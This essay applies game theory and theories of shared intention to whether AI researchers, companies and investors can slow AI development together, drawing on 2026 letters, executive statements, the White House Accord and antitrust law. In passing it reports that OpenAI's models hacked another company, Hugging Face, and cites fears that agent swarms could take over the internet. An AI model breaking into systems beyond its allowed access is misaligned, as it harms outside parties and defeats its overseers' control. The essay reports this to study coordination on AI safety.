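In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules of their experiment. Six people each started with €40, and in each of ten rounds each could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If it did not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money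 too, depending on the group.

Most groups failed to reach the target, and even at a risk of 90 per cent only about half succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups missed it by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players had paid almost enough and still weren't safe.

Failures at the lower risks are not necessarily failures to cooperate. If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each person keeps €20. If nobody pays, each person keeps an average of €4 at a risk of 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. In purely financial terms, the group clearly gains by reaching the target only at the highest risk. (Some players may also have cared that the money in the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.)

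At the highest risk, the game is close to a stag hunt. If the other five players pay €100 between them, Ann keeps €20 by paying the last €20 and an average of only €4 by paying nothing. So she has an individual reason to pay if she expects the others to pay exactly their share. But she would prefer them to cover hers too, so the players also disagree over how to divide the burden. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 per cent game with unequal starting sums of €20 to €60 and reported that the burden was unjustly distributed.

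Later work tried to make success more likely in larger groups. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11, raising the target in proportion to group size, and found that very limited communication helped. This is more encouraging than the weakest-link results. One likely reason is that others can make up for a person who does too little, which is impossible in a weakest-link game. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared single groups of nine with groups split into three subgroups of three. As the title indicates, the results favoured the approach of political economist Elinor Ostrom, who thought action in many smaller units could help with global problems.

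Groups face a much harder problem when they don't know how much they must do to avoid a danger. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* follows up their earlier experiments on this question. In those experiments, players almost always cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold if they knew where it lay, even when they were unsure how bad crossing it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of its location.

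A change to Milinski's game shows why. Suppose the risk is 90 per cent and the target is equally likely to be any amount between €60 and €180. Each of the six players has paid €20, so the fund holds €120 and has an even chance of being enough. If Ann pays one more euro, the chance of success rises by 1 in 120.

- Without the extra payment, she would have a 55 per cent chance of keeping that euro (50 per cent if the fund is enough, plus 5 per cent if it isn't and she is lucky). Paying it therefore costs her 55 cents on average.
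- Each player has about €20 at stake, so the higher chance of success is worth 20 × 0.9 ÷ 120 = €0.15 to each of them. That is 15 cents for Ann and 90 cents for the whole group.

Ann's payment benefits the group but leaves her worse off, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the target were instead somewhere between €115 and €125, one more euro would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. That increase would be worth €1.80 to Ann, so she would have an individual reason to pay. Being slightly unsure of the target therefore need not stop people from cooperating, though being very unsure can.

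When groups reach a known threshold, this mainly shows that people can coordinate, because players who reason as individuals can also succeed if they expect the others to pay. When the threshold is uncertain, players who reason as individuals would pay less than the group needs, so team reasoning or altruism would raise contributions. The collapse of cooperation in this condition suggests that neither was common or strong enough to sustain it. Some players may still have been willing to act as team members but thought too few others would pay to bring the fund near the threshold.

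### Shared intention without close contact

Theories of shared intention explain how people keep to a plan, but most begin with small groups. Bratman describes cases such as two people singing a duet or friends going to New York, not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. He thinks his account may help with larger cases such as law and democracy, but he leaves these aside.

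A group's size alone doesn't rule out a shared intention of his kind. He allows a person to intend something on behalf of a loosely defined group, for example that "those of us in this part of the park", or enough of them, run towards a crashed plane. His other conditions are harder for a large group to meet. A thousand skippers could each intend that the fleet save the fishery, but they could hardly adjust to one another day by day or make all their detailed plans fit together.

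Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, extends Bratman's approach to what he calls massively shared agency. Large organizations contain many people who work only for the pay and don't care whether the organization succeeds. Shapiro thinks they can still act together if there is a plan designed for the group and they can find out their own parts in it and accept them. On this view, humanity could act on a plan drafted by a mere convener if enough people accepted it. But in Shapiro's main examples, somebody has the authority to fill gaps in the plan and settle disputes about it. Without such a person, people who accept the same plan may follow it in incompatible ways.

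Christopher Kutz sets an even weaker condition for acting together in *Complicity* (2000). In his view, people act together if each intends to do her part in something they do collectively and their ideas of it overlap enough. They need not know one another or respond to what the others do. He uses this to argue that people can share responsibility for what a large group does even when their own contributions make no difference, as with individual airmen in the bombing of Dresden.

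By Kutz's standard, millions of strangers who each refuse to buy a product as part of a boycott are acting together. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person who intends only her own part may not be committed to the activity as a whole. Humanity could therefore easily count as acting together on Kutz's account, but there would be little to hold people to the plan.

Many people can produce a harmful result without intending it together. The encyclopedia's example is severe environmental damage. No single polluter does enough harm to count as intending it, and the polluters together don't seem integrated enough to intend anything. If humanity ruined a fishery this way, it would not follow that humanity had chosen to, or that the same unorganized people could choose to stop.

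Gilbert makes the most ambitious claim about group size. In *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006), she argues that the members of a whole population can be jointly committed without knowing one another personally. As in a pair, they must openly express their readiness to commit themselves in this way, and it must be common knowledge that they have done so. They can refer to one another by a general description such as "the people living on this island".

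If humanity had a joint commitment like this, it would be very stable, because nobody could cancel it alone, but it would be hard to create. According to the encyclopedia, Gilbert has worried about whether requiring people to express their readiness limits how far her theory can explain political obligation. Billions of people have never expressed readiness for any particular plan, and it would be hard to justify treating their silence as consent. Critics also suspect that the theory is circular, because expressing readiness together seems to be a shared activity that would already need a joint commitment.

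The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Brian Epstein's point that a group's shared action may depend on people outside the group. For example, a sergeant at arms may have to convene a meeting before the members can decide anything. Similarly, someone with no power to bind people could give them an occasion to express their readiness by calling a worldwide vote or collecting pledges.

### Whether humanity can choose as one agent

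Pettit and Rovane's requirement that a group agent keep its judgments consistent can be hard to meet. The encyclopedia illustrates this with three colleagues deciding whether to take a train from the airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colleague A** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
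| **Colleague B** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Colleague C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the three conditions, but everyone votes against taking the train. The group's four verdicts are inconsistent, although each colleague's own answers are consistent. Pettit proposes that the group vote only on the conditions and accept what follows from them, which here means taking the train. The group would then hold a view that none of its members holds, and Pettit takes this as a sign that the group can have a mind of its own.

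An unorganized crowd has no way to make its collective judgments consistent. A worldwide survey might find that most people think a technology is dangerous, most think a pause would work and most think it is affordable, but most also oppose a pause. Nobody would have the task of noticing the inconsistency, and there would be no procedure for removing it. So on Pettit and Rovane's view, humanity can't currently choose anything. It could become an agent by adopting a procedure for reaching collective judgments. But if the procedure decided for people who disagreed with the result, humanity would have come close to creating a central authority.

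One objection to group minds is that if the colleagues follow Pettit's procedure because each of them wants the group to be consistent, their individual intentions may explain everything the group does. But even if the group has no mind of its own, it still needs a procedure, because someone has to count the votes and draw the conclusion.

Gold and Sugden's theory does not require a group agent of this kind. If it is common knowledge in a population that people think of themselves as a team, and one combination of actions is plainly best, each person can work out her part without anyone having decided for the group. Humanity could choose together in this sense without being organized.

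But it could do so only in favourable circumstances. The problem would need one obvious answer, such as the same limit for everyone, because billions of people can't settle a tie or a dispute over U by thinking about it separately. A public event would have to make it clear that others see the problem in the same way. The plan would also have to work even if many people ignored it, because if any one of billions could undo the result, no realistic level of confidence in the others would be enough.

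Many problems that affect everyone don't require everyone to act. If a few parties can achieve something alone, they can treat themselves as the group. Weber's experiments suggest that they should then let others join slowly and make sure newcomers can see the group's record. But if the few achieve nothing until many more have joined, they have to accept losses in the meantime, and they need a reason to expect the others to join.

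## Restraint by AI researchers

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers. They can refuse work, speak out or resign, alone or by agreement with others, without a central authority. They seem better placed than humanity as a whole to reason as a team, because there are far fewer of them and they can talk to one another.

Nobody appears to have applied team reasoning or shared intention to AI developers in published work, so any conclusion about them is an inference from the general theories. Writers on AI competition have mostly used standard game theory. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), for example, argues that developers can try to solve a collective action problem by changing the situation until cooperation is rational for each of them. More trust between companies and a smaller gap between winning and losing the race would both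 help. Team reasoners might cooperate without such changes, but only if the premises of their reasoning hold.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that once AI systems can do AI research, progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing this kind of development.

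The signatories want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a pause. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and several co-founders of Anthropic, among them its chief executive. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, but neither has power over the signatories.

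*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 people had signed, about 10 per cent of employees. At OpenAI, 350 had signed, about 3 per cent. Another 199 signatures came from Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Trask put their share at about 2 per cent, but he seems to have divided by DeepMind's staff alone, since Google as a whole is far larger. These shares probably understate support among the people who matter most, since senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Someone who didn't sign may also agree with the statement, or never have seen it.

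### What the signatories share

The signatories present themselves as one group of employees from rival companies, which is some evidence that they identify with a group wider than their employers. The Hugging Face incident may have helped, because it gave them all the same warning at the same time. But their comments also mention other groups. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, for example, wrote that a US-supported effort matters for the liberties of the free world.

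Researchers can even identify with humanity and still race. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues understood the risks but were trying to be first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Restricted team reasoning can lead to this conclusion because it takes the behaviour of outsiders as fixed. If OpenAI will race whatever happens, it may be best for humanity that Anthropic wins. People at OpenAI can reason the same way about Anthropic. Both companies then race for humanity's sake because the staff of each believe the other is outside the team.

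The signatories agree even less about the objective and how to pursue it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. They can all support developing the tools, but they might disagree once somebody proposed using them.

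John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that comes directly from the theory of coordination, saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The list of names is public, so each signatory can see who else signed and knows that the others can see her name. A signatory who had worried privately about the pace of development now knows that leading scientists at rival companies share at least some of her concern, and that they know she shares theirs.

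The statement's wording limits how much researchers can learn from the signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to be far more dangerous than the statement suggests, complained that a reader might take "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of secure systems, while a signatory might mean future AI replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it because clearer language would have attracted fewer signatures. That is probably true, but the ambiguity means readers can't tell which danger each signatory had in mind.

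The statement also lacks a profile, since it doesn't say what each researcher should do, so researchers have little to assure one another of. On Gilbert's account, the signatories may have jointly committed to making a request, but they fulfilled that commitment by publishing it. If one of them then went back to automating AI research, the others would have no standing to rebuke her for breaking her word.

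### What their appeal to a government means

The request for government help with tools for pacing does not imply that researchers and companies need a central authority to restrain themselves. If a government paid for a reliable way to check how fast companies were training their models, it would gain no power over foreign companies, but rivals could use the results to assure one another. Schulman wants companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government becomes involved.

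Jason Wolfe of OpenAI has a different reason for involving governments. He thinks democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should decide the pace of progress. Someone could hold this view even if the companies were able to restrain themselves.

It seems more significant that the signatories made no personal pledge. They could have promised to stop automating AI research if, say, 80 per cent of their counterparts made the same promise. Such a pledge would have required nothing of anyone until enough people had joined, but it would have given each signatory a definite part to play. The organizers may have had good reason to avoid it, since people who disagree about whether a slowdown is desirable would be unlikely to promise one.

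### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists went further in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some feared creating bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* for a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asking researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee could not punish anyone who refused, but Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium.

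The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at an international conference at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but that the most dangerous ones should still wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded, and it could withhold money from those who broke them. By then the scientists had already restrained themselves for months without a central authority.

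In team reasoning terms, the letter made every reader's part obvious. A biologist could tell whether her next experiment was on the list, and she didn't have to agree with the others about how great the danger was. James Watson signed the letter and then argued at Asilomar for lifting the moratorium. Holding back was also fairly easy, because it was temporary and left plenty of other experiments to do.

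Biologists could be assured of each other's restraint more easily than AI researchers could be. Relatively few laboratories had the necessary materials and skills. Academic scientists get credit by publishing their methods, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to reveal it to benefit from it. For the same reason, the moratorium doesn't prove that biologists reasoned as a team, since even a scientist who thought only of her own career had good reason to follow Berg's letter.

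An AI company can profit from a method without publishing it. Berg doubted that commercial science could repeat Asilomar. In *Nature* in 2008, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

Secrecy also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two profit-maximizing companies. Each chooses how fast to develop its AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If either company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is for both to keep pace with safety research, and at intermediate levels either is possible. Companies could therefore slow down without team reasoning, although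 at intermediate levels they would still need a way to settle on the slower equilibrium. But restraint is harder to sustain if each company can hide its progress until it releases a product, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Researchers see this progress before outsiders do, so they might help most by making it visible, even if they never refuse any work.

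### When one scientist goes ahead

Biologists were less successful at preventing the birth of gene-edited children. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A few scientists abroad had known of his plans, and some had objected privately, but none stopped him. A court in Shenzhen later sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

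He had never promised to hold back, and he didn't accept the norm that others had announced. His case resembles a weakest-link game in one respect, since one person was enough to end universal restraint. But most of the benefit of restraint survived, because other scientists condemned the experiment instead of hurrying to copy it. AI researchers could count on a similar recovery only if the first breach did limited damage. If one company could cause a worldwide disaster by going ahead, its rivals would not help much by keeping their word.

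### Refusing military work

AI staff have come closest to a shared refusal over military uses of AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at almost a thousand. The signatories, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), accuse the Pentagon of dividing the companies by making each fear that another will give in, and add that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

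Unlike "Pacing the Frontier", this letter set out a profile of actions, in which every company would refuse the same two uses, but it left the decisive actions to executives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company's Pentagon contract would include Anthropic's limits, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, the contract OpenAI eventually accepted allows AI in autonomous "kill chains".

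In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). About a third stayed anonymous, so colleagues could learn how many people objected but not who all of them were. Google signed a deal anyway. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that several DeepMind employees have since resigned over it, including the engineer Sofia Liguori in October. Google says its agreements include conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but those who left consider these conditions weak. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori concluded that petitions weren't enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

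In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to improve drone strikes, and several resigned. Google let its Maven contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025. The employees had changed the company's policy without gaining any way to enforce the change.

### How easily a company can replace them

Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies listen to their staff partly because they fear losing people they need. The threat of leaving weakens quickly if others can do the same work. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 researchers who could build its next model and needs any 60 of them. The work stops only if at least 41 refuse, or at least 61 if the company can hire 20 replacements. If each researcher independently has an even chance of refusing, the chance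 that enough refuse is about 97 per cent without replacements but only about 2 per cent with them.

If a researcher in this company knows that only 30 of her colleagues are on the team, restricted team reasoning gives her no reason to refuse. If they all refused, the model would go ahead anyway, and the team would lose its influence inside the company. When each departure slows the work a little, refusing can still help, but it slows the most cautious company most. If everyone in Trask's count resigned, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its staff and OpenAI about a thirtieth.

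Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* therefore proposes that staff organize across companies. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic would otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If they said yes, both groups could refuse without giving the other company a lead. This is a conditional pledge with a specific trigger, so it supplies the profile and some of the assurance that "Pacing the Frontier" lacks. Other companies could still go ahead, and the arrangement might be on the edge of what the law allows. US law also doesn't protect people from being fired for a strike unrelated to their working conditions, but the post argues that this lack of protection hardly matters because top researchers are so hard to replace.

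Some AI company staff have begun to organize. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which a former OpenAI employee announced in September, aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Six employees told the newspaper that staff were urging executives to pause. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarizes a later account in which researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. None of these reports describes a coordinated strike.

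Researchers may not have long to arrange a strike. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI systems could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and a company whose systems could do the strikers' work would have little reason to bargain with them.

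## Restraint by AI companies and their investors

Researchers can press a company to slow down, but its executives decide whether it does. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. Each controls far more than any single researcher does, but may also have more to lose, because a company that holds back alone can lose customers and investors to one that carries on.

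### What the chief executives said in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI systems were starting to help build their successors and that this process could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

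He wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else.

The replies came within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman, who went furthest, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

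Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

| Act | Kind | Reasoning that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic commits to outside evaluators | Unilateral step | Individual reasoning, if it expects credit from staff, customers or lawmakers; team reasoning, if it wants to give rivals assurance |
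| OpenAI promises the same | Matched step | Reciprocity, competition for a good reputation, or team reasoning |
| Musk and Hassabis agree with Amodei | Endorsement | Almost any, since neither took on a part |
| Meta delays a model but sees no need for a general slowdown | Unilateral step | Individual reasoning about Meta's own risks |

The endorsements are the weakest evidence of restraint. Aumann's argument about promises in the stag hunt applies to them, because a company gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not it intends to slow down too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Zuckerberg endorsed less than Musk did, but he had delayed something.

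OpenAI's promise has more substance, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned as a team. In a repeated game, Ann can hold back because Bob did, and because she expects him to stop holding back if she doesn't. A reciprocator like Ann would have matched Anthropic's step, and so would a team reasoner. The two might have acted differently if the best plan had required more of one company than another, but Amodei proposed the same part for everyone.

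Companies may also match one another's safety practices to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he is right, a safety practice can spread even when every company acts only in its own interest. This probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for a long slowdown, since many recruits also want to work on the best models.

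Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's first step. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed down equally, it would keep its lead.

Amodei and Altman also did not clearly make a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Each announced what his own company would do, so either could change his mind without the other's consent.

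### Promises to pause and actual pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. The promise was always weaker than it sounded, because the policy let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. That February, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

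Restricted team reasoning could support Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, since a pause that rivals ignore might only remove a cautious company from the competition. But a company that cared only about profit would have dropped the promise too. Whatever the motive, a promise that one party can cancel alone gives the others little assurance, because a rival that had slowed down in reliance on it could not have made Anthropic keep it.

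In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a highly critical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism seems fair, because a single refusal releases everybody, as in the earlier example where all five companies had to hold back. A pledge that took effect once most of the leading companies had joined would be harder to escape, but the members would have to accept that someone else might not slow down.

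OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work without any pledge from their rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and suspended work on its next model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

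Individual reasoning is enough to explain these pauses. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, whatever its rivals do. In a similar case in Conitzer's model, each player holds back without being prompted.

On 30 November Amodei revealed another delay at Anthropic, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100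 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, so a company acting alone can delay only briefly if it wants to stay ahead. Amodei also wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic is willing to wait by itself. The gap is what one would expect if Anthropic would wait longer once assured that its rivals would too. But he describes the 14 days as an experiment, so the gap may have other causes.

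On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI asked every leading company to make the same commitment but gave no threshold or timetable. The other companies could agree to the commitment and still not know what each of them was supposed to do.

### The White House Accord

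On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AI Central's newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this.

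The 308-word accord sets no deadlines, names no auditors and provides no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The US government is a central authority over these companies in other matters, but here it only convened them.

The accord gives each company a part to play, which the September endorsements did not. Everyone also knows that all six signed, including Zuckerberg, who had seen no need for a general slowdown. He could sign because the accord's four measures don't require anyone to slow down. AI Central argues that every signatory already had similar controls. If so, signing required very little of them and is weak evidence of what they would do if restraint required large sacrifices.

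The accord might still matter later, since it says that turning its measures into law may make sense over time. AI Central suspects that the companies are writing rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors would struggle to afford to follow. This would explain why rivals who agree on little else could all sign.

### Letting outsiders check

A company can't rely on its rivals to hold back if it can't see whether they are doing so. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator could in principle work inside several companies and tell each whether the others were keeping to a plan, without passing on their trade secrets.

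Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

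Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks. thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rivals therefore learn something from METR, but not enough to match a long slowdown with confidence.

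The training delay is even harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because false statements in it can bring legal penalties.

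### When slowing down together is illegal

Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies to limit the pace of AI would be legally difficult. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

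A court could treat a joint slowdown by AI companies as an agreement to restrict output, and a concern for safety would then probably not be a valid defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each decided its own timetable. A statute on joint research offers only part of the protection they would need.

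Section 1 doesn't apply to a company that slows down entirely on its own, or to a rival that independently decides to copy it. The law therefore favours unilateral and matched steps over conditional pledges, which look much more like offers to make a deal. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, describes four ways to organize a pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

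- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers share an auditor and agree that they will all pause if any one model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to test their models and pause.

The two middle versions are agreements between rivals, so they carry the greatest risk under competition law. This leaves the voluntary version, which provides the least assurance, and the legal requirement, which needs a central authority.

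Public statements about restraint can also expose companies to antitrust claims. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and say the companies made the agreement entirely in public. They also cite an OpenAI executive's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

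These are allegations, and the companies may well have made no agreement. But the case shows how competition law conflicts with what team reasoners need. US courts can punish companies for agreeing to slow down, and no comparable body makes them slow down. The public statements that help companies establish common knowledge and assurance can also become evidence against them.

The law exists for a good reason, because a cartel can be a team too. If U is the sellers' combined profit, team reasoning leads them to charge more and produce less at their customers' expense. Whether the rest of us should want companies to think as "we" depends on whose interests they count. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for a technology that affects everyone.

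Amodei suggested that a government could mediate between the companies or waive competition law for some safety discussions. A waiver would allow companies to restrain themselves but not require it. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of the steps it can take alone.

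### What investors could do together

Investors could put conditions on new funding, vote together at shareholder meetings or publish joint demands. Some have a stronger interest in restraint than the companies do. In the fishing game from the first section, suppose an investor owns half of Ann's boat and half of Bob's. She receives the average payoff, which is 3 if both hold back, 2.5 if one does and 2 if neither does. She doesn't need team reasoning to want both to hold back, because she bears the harm each boat does to the other. A pension fund that owns shares across the economy is in a similar position if a disaster at one AI company would damage the rest of the fund's holdings.

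The main obstacle to funding conditions is that a company can easily replace one fund's money with another's, whereas it may need a particular researcher's skills. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and Tech Trenches puts Anthropic's public offering at $81 billion. An investor that insists on a slowdown may lose its place to one that doesn't. Conditions would work only if so many investors insisted on them that the company couldn't raise the money elsewhere.

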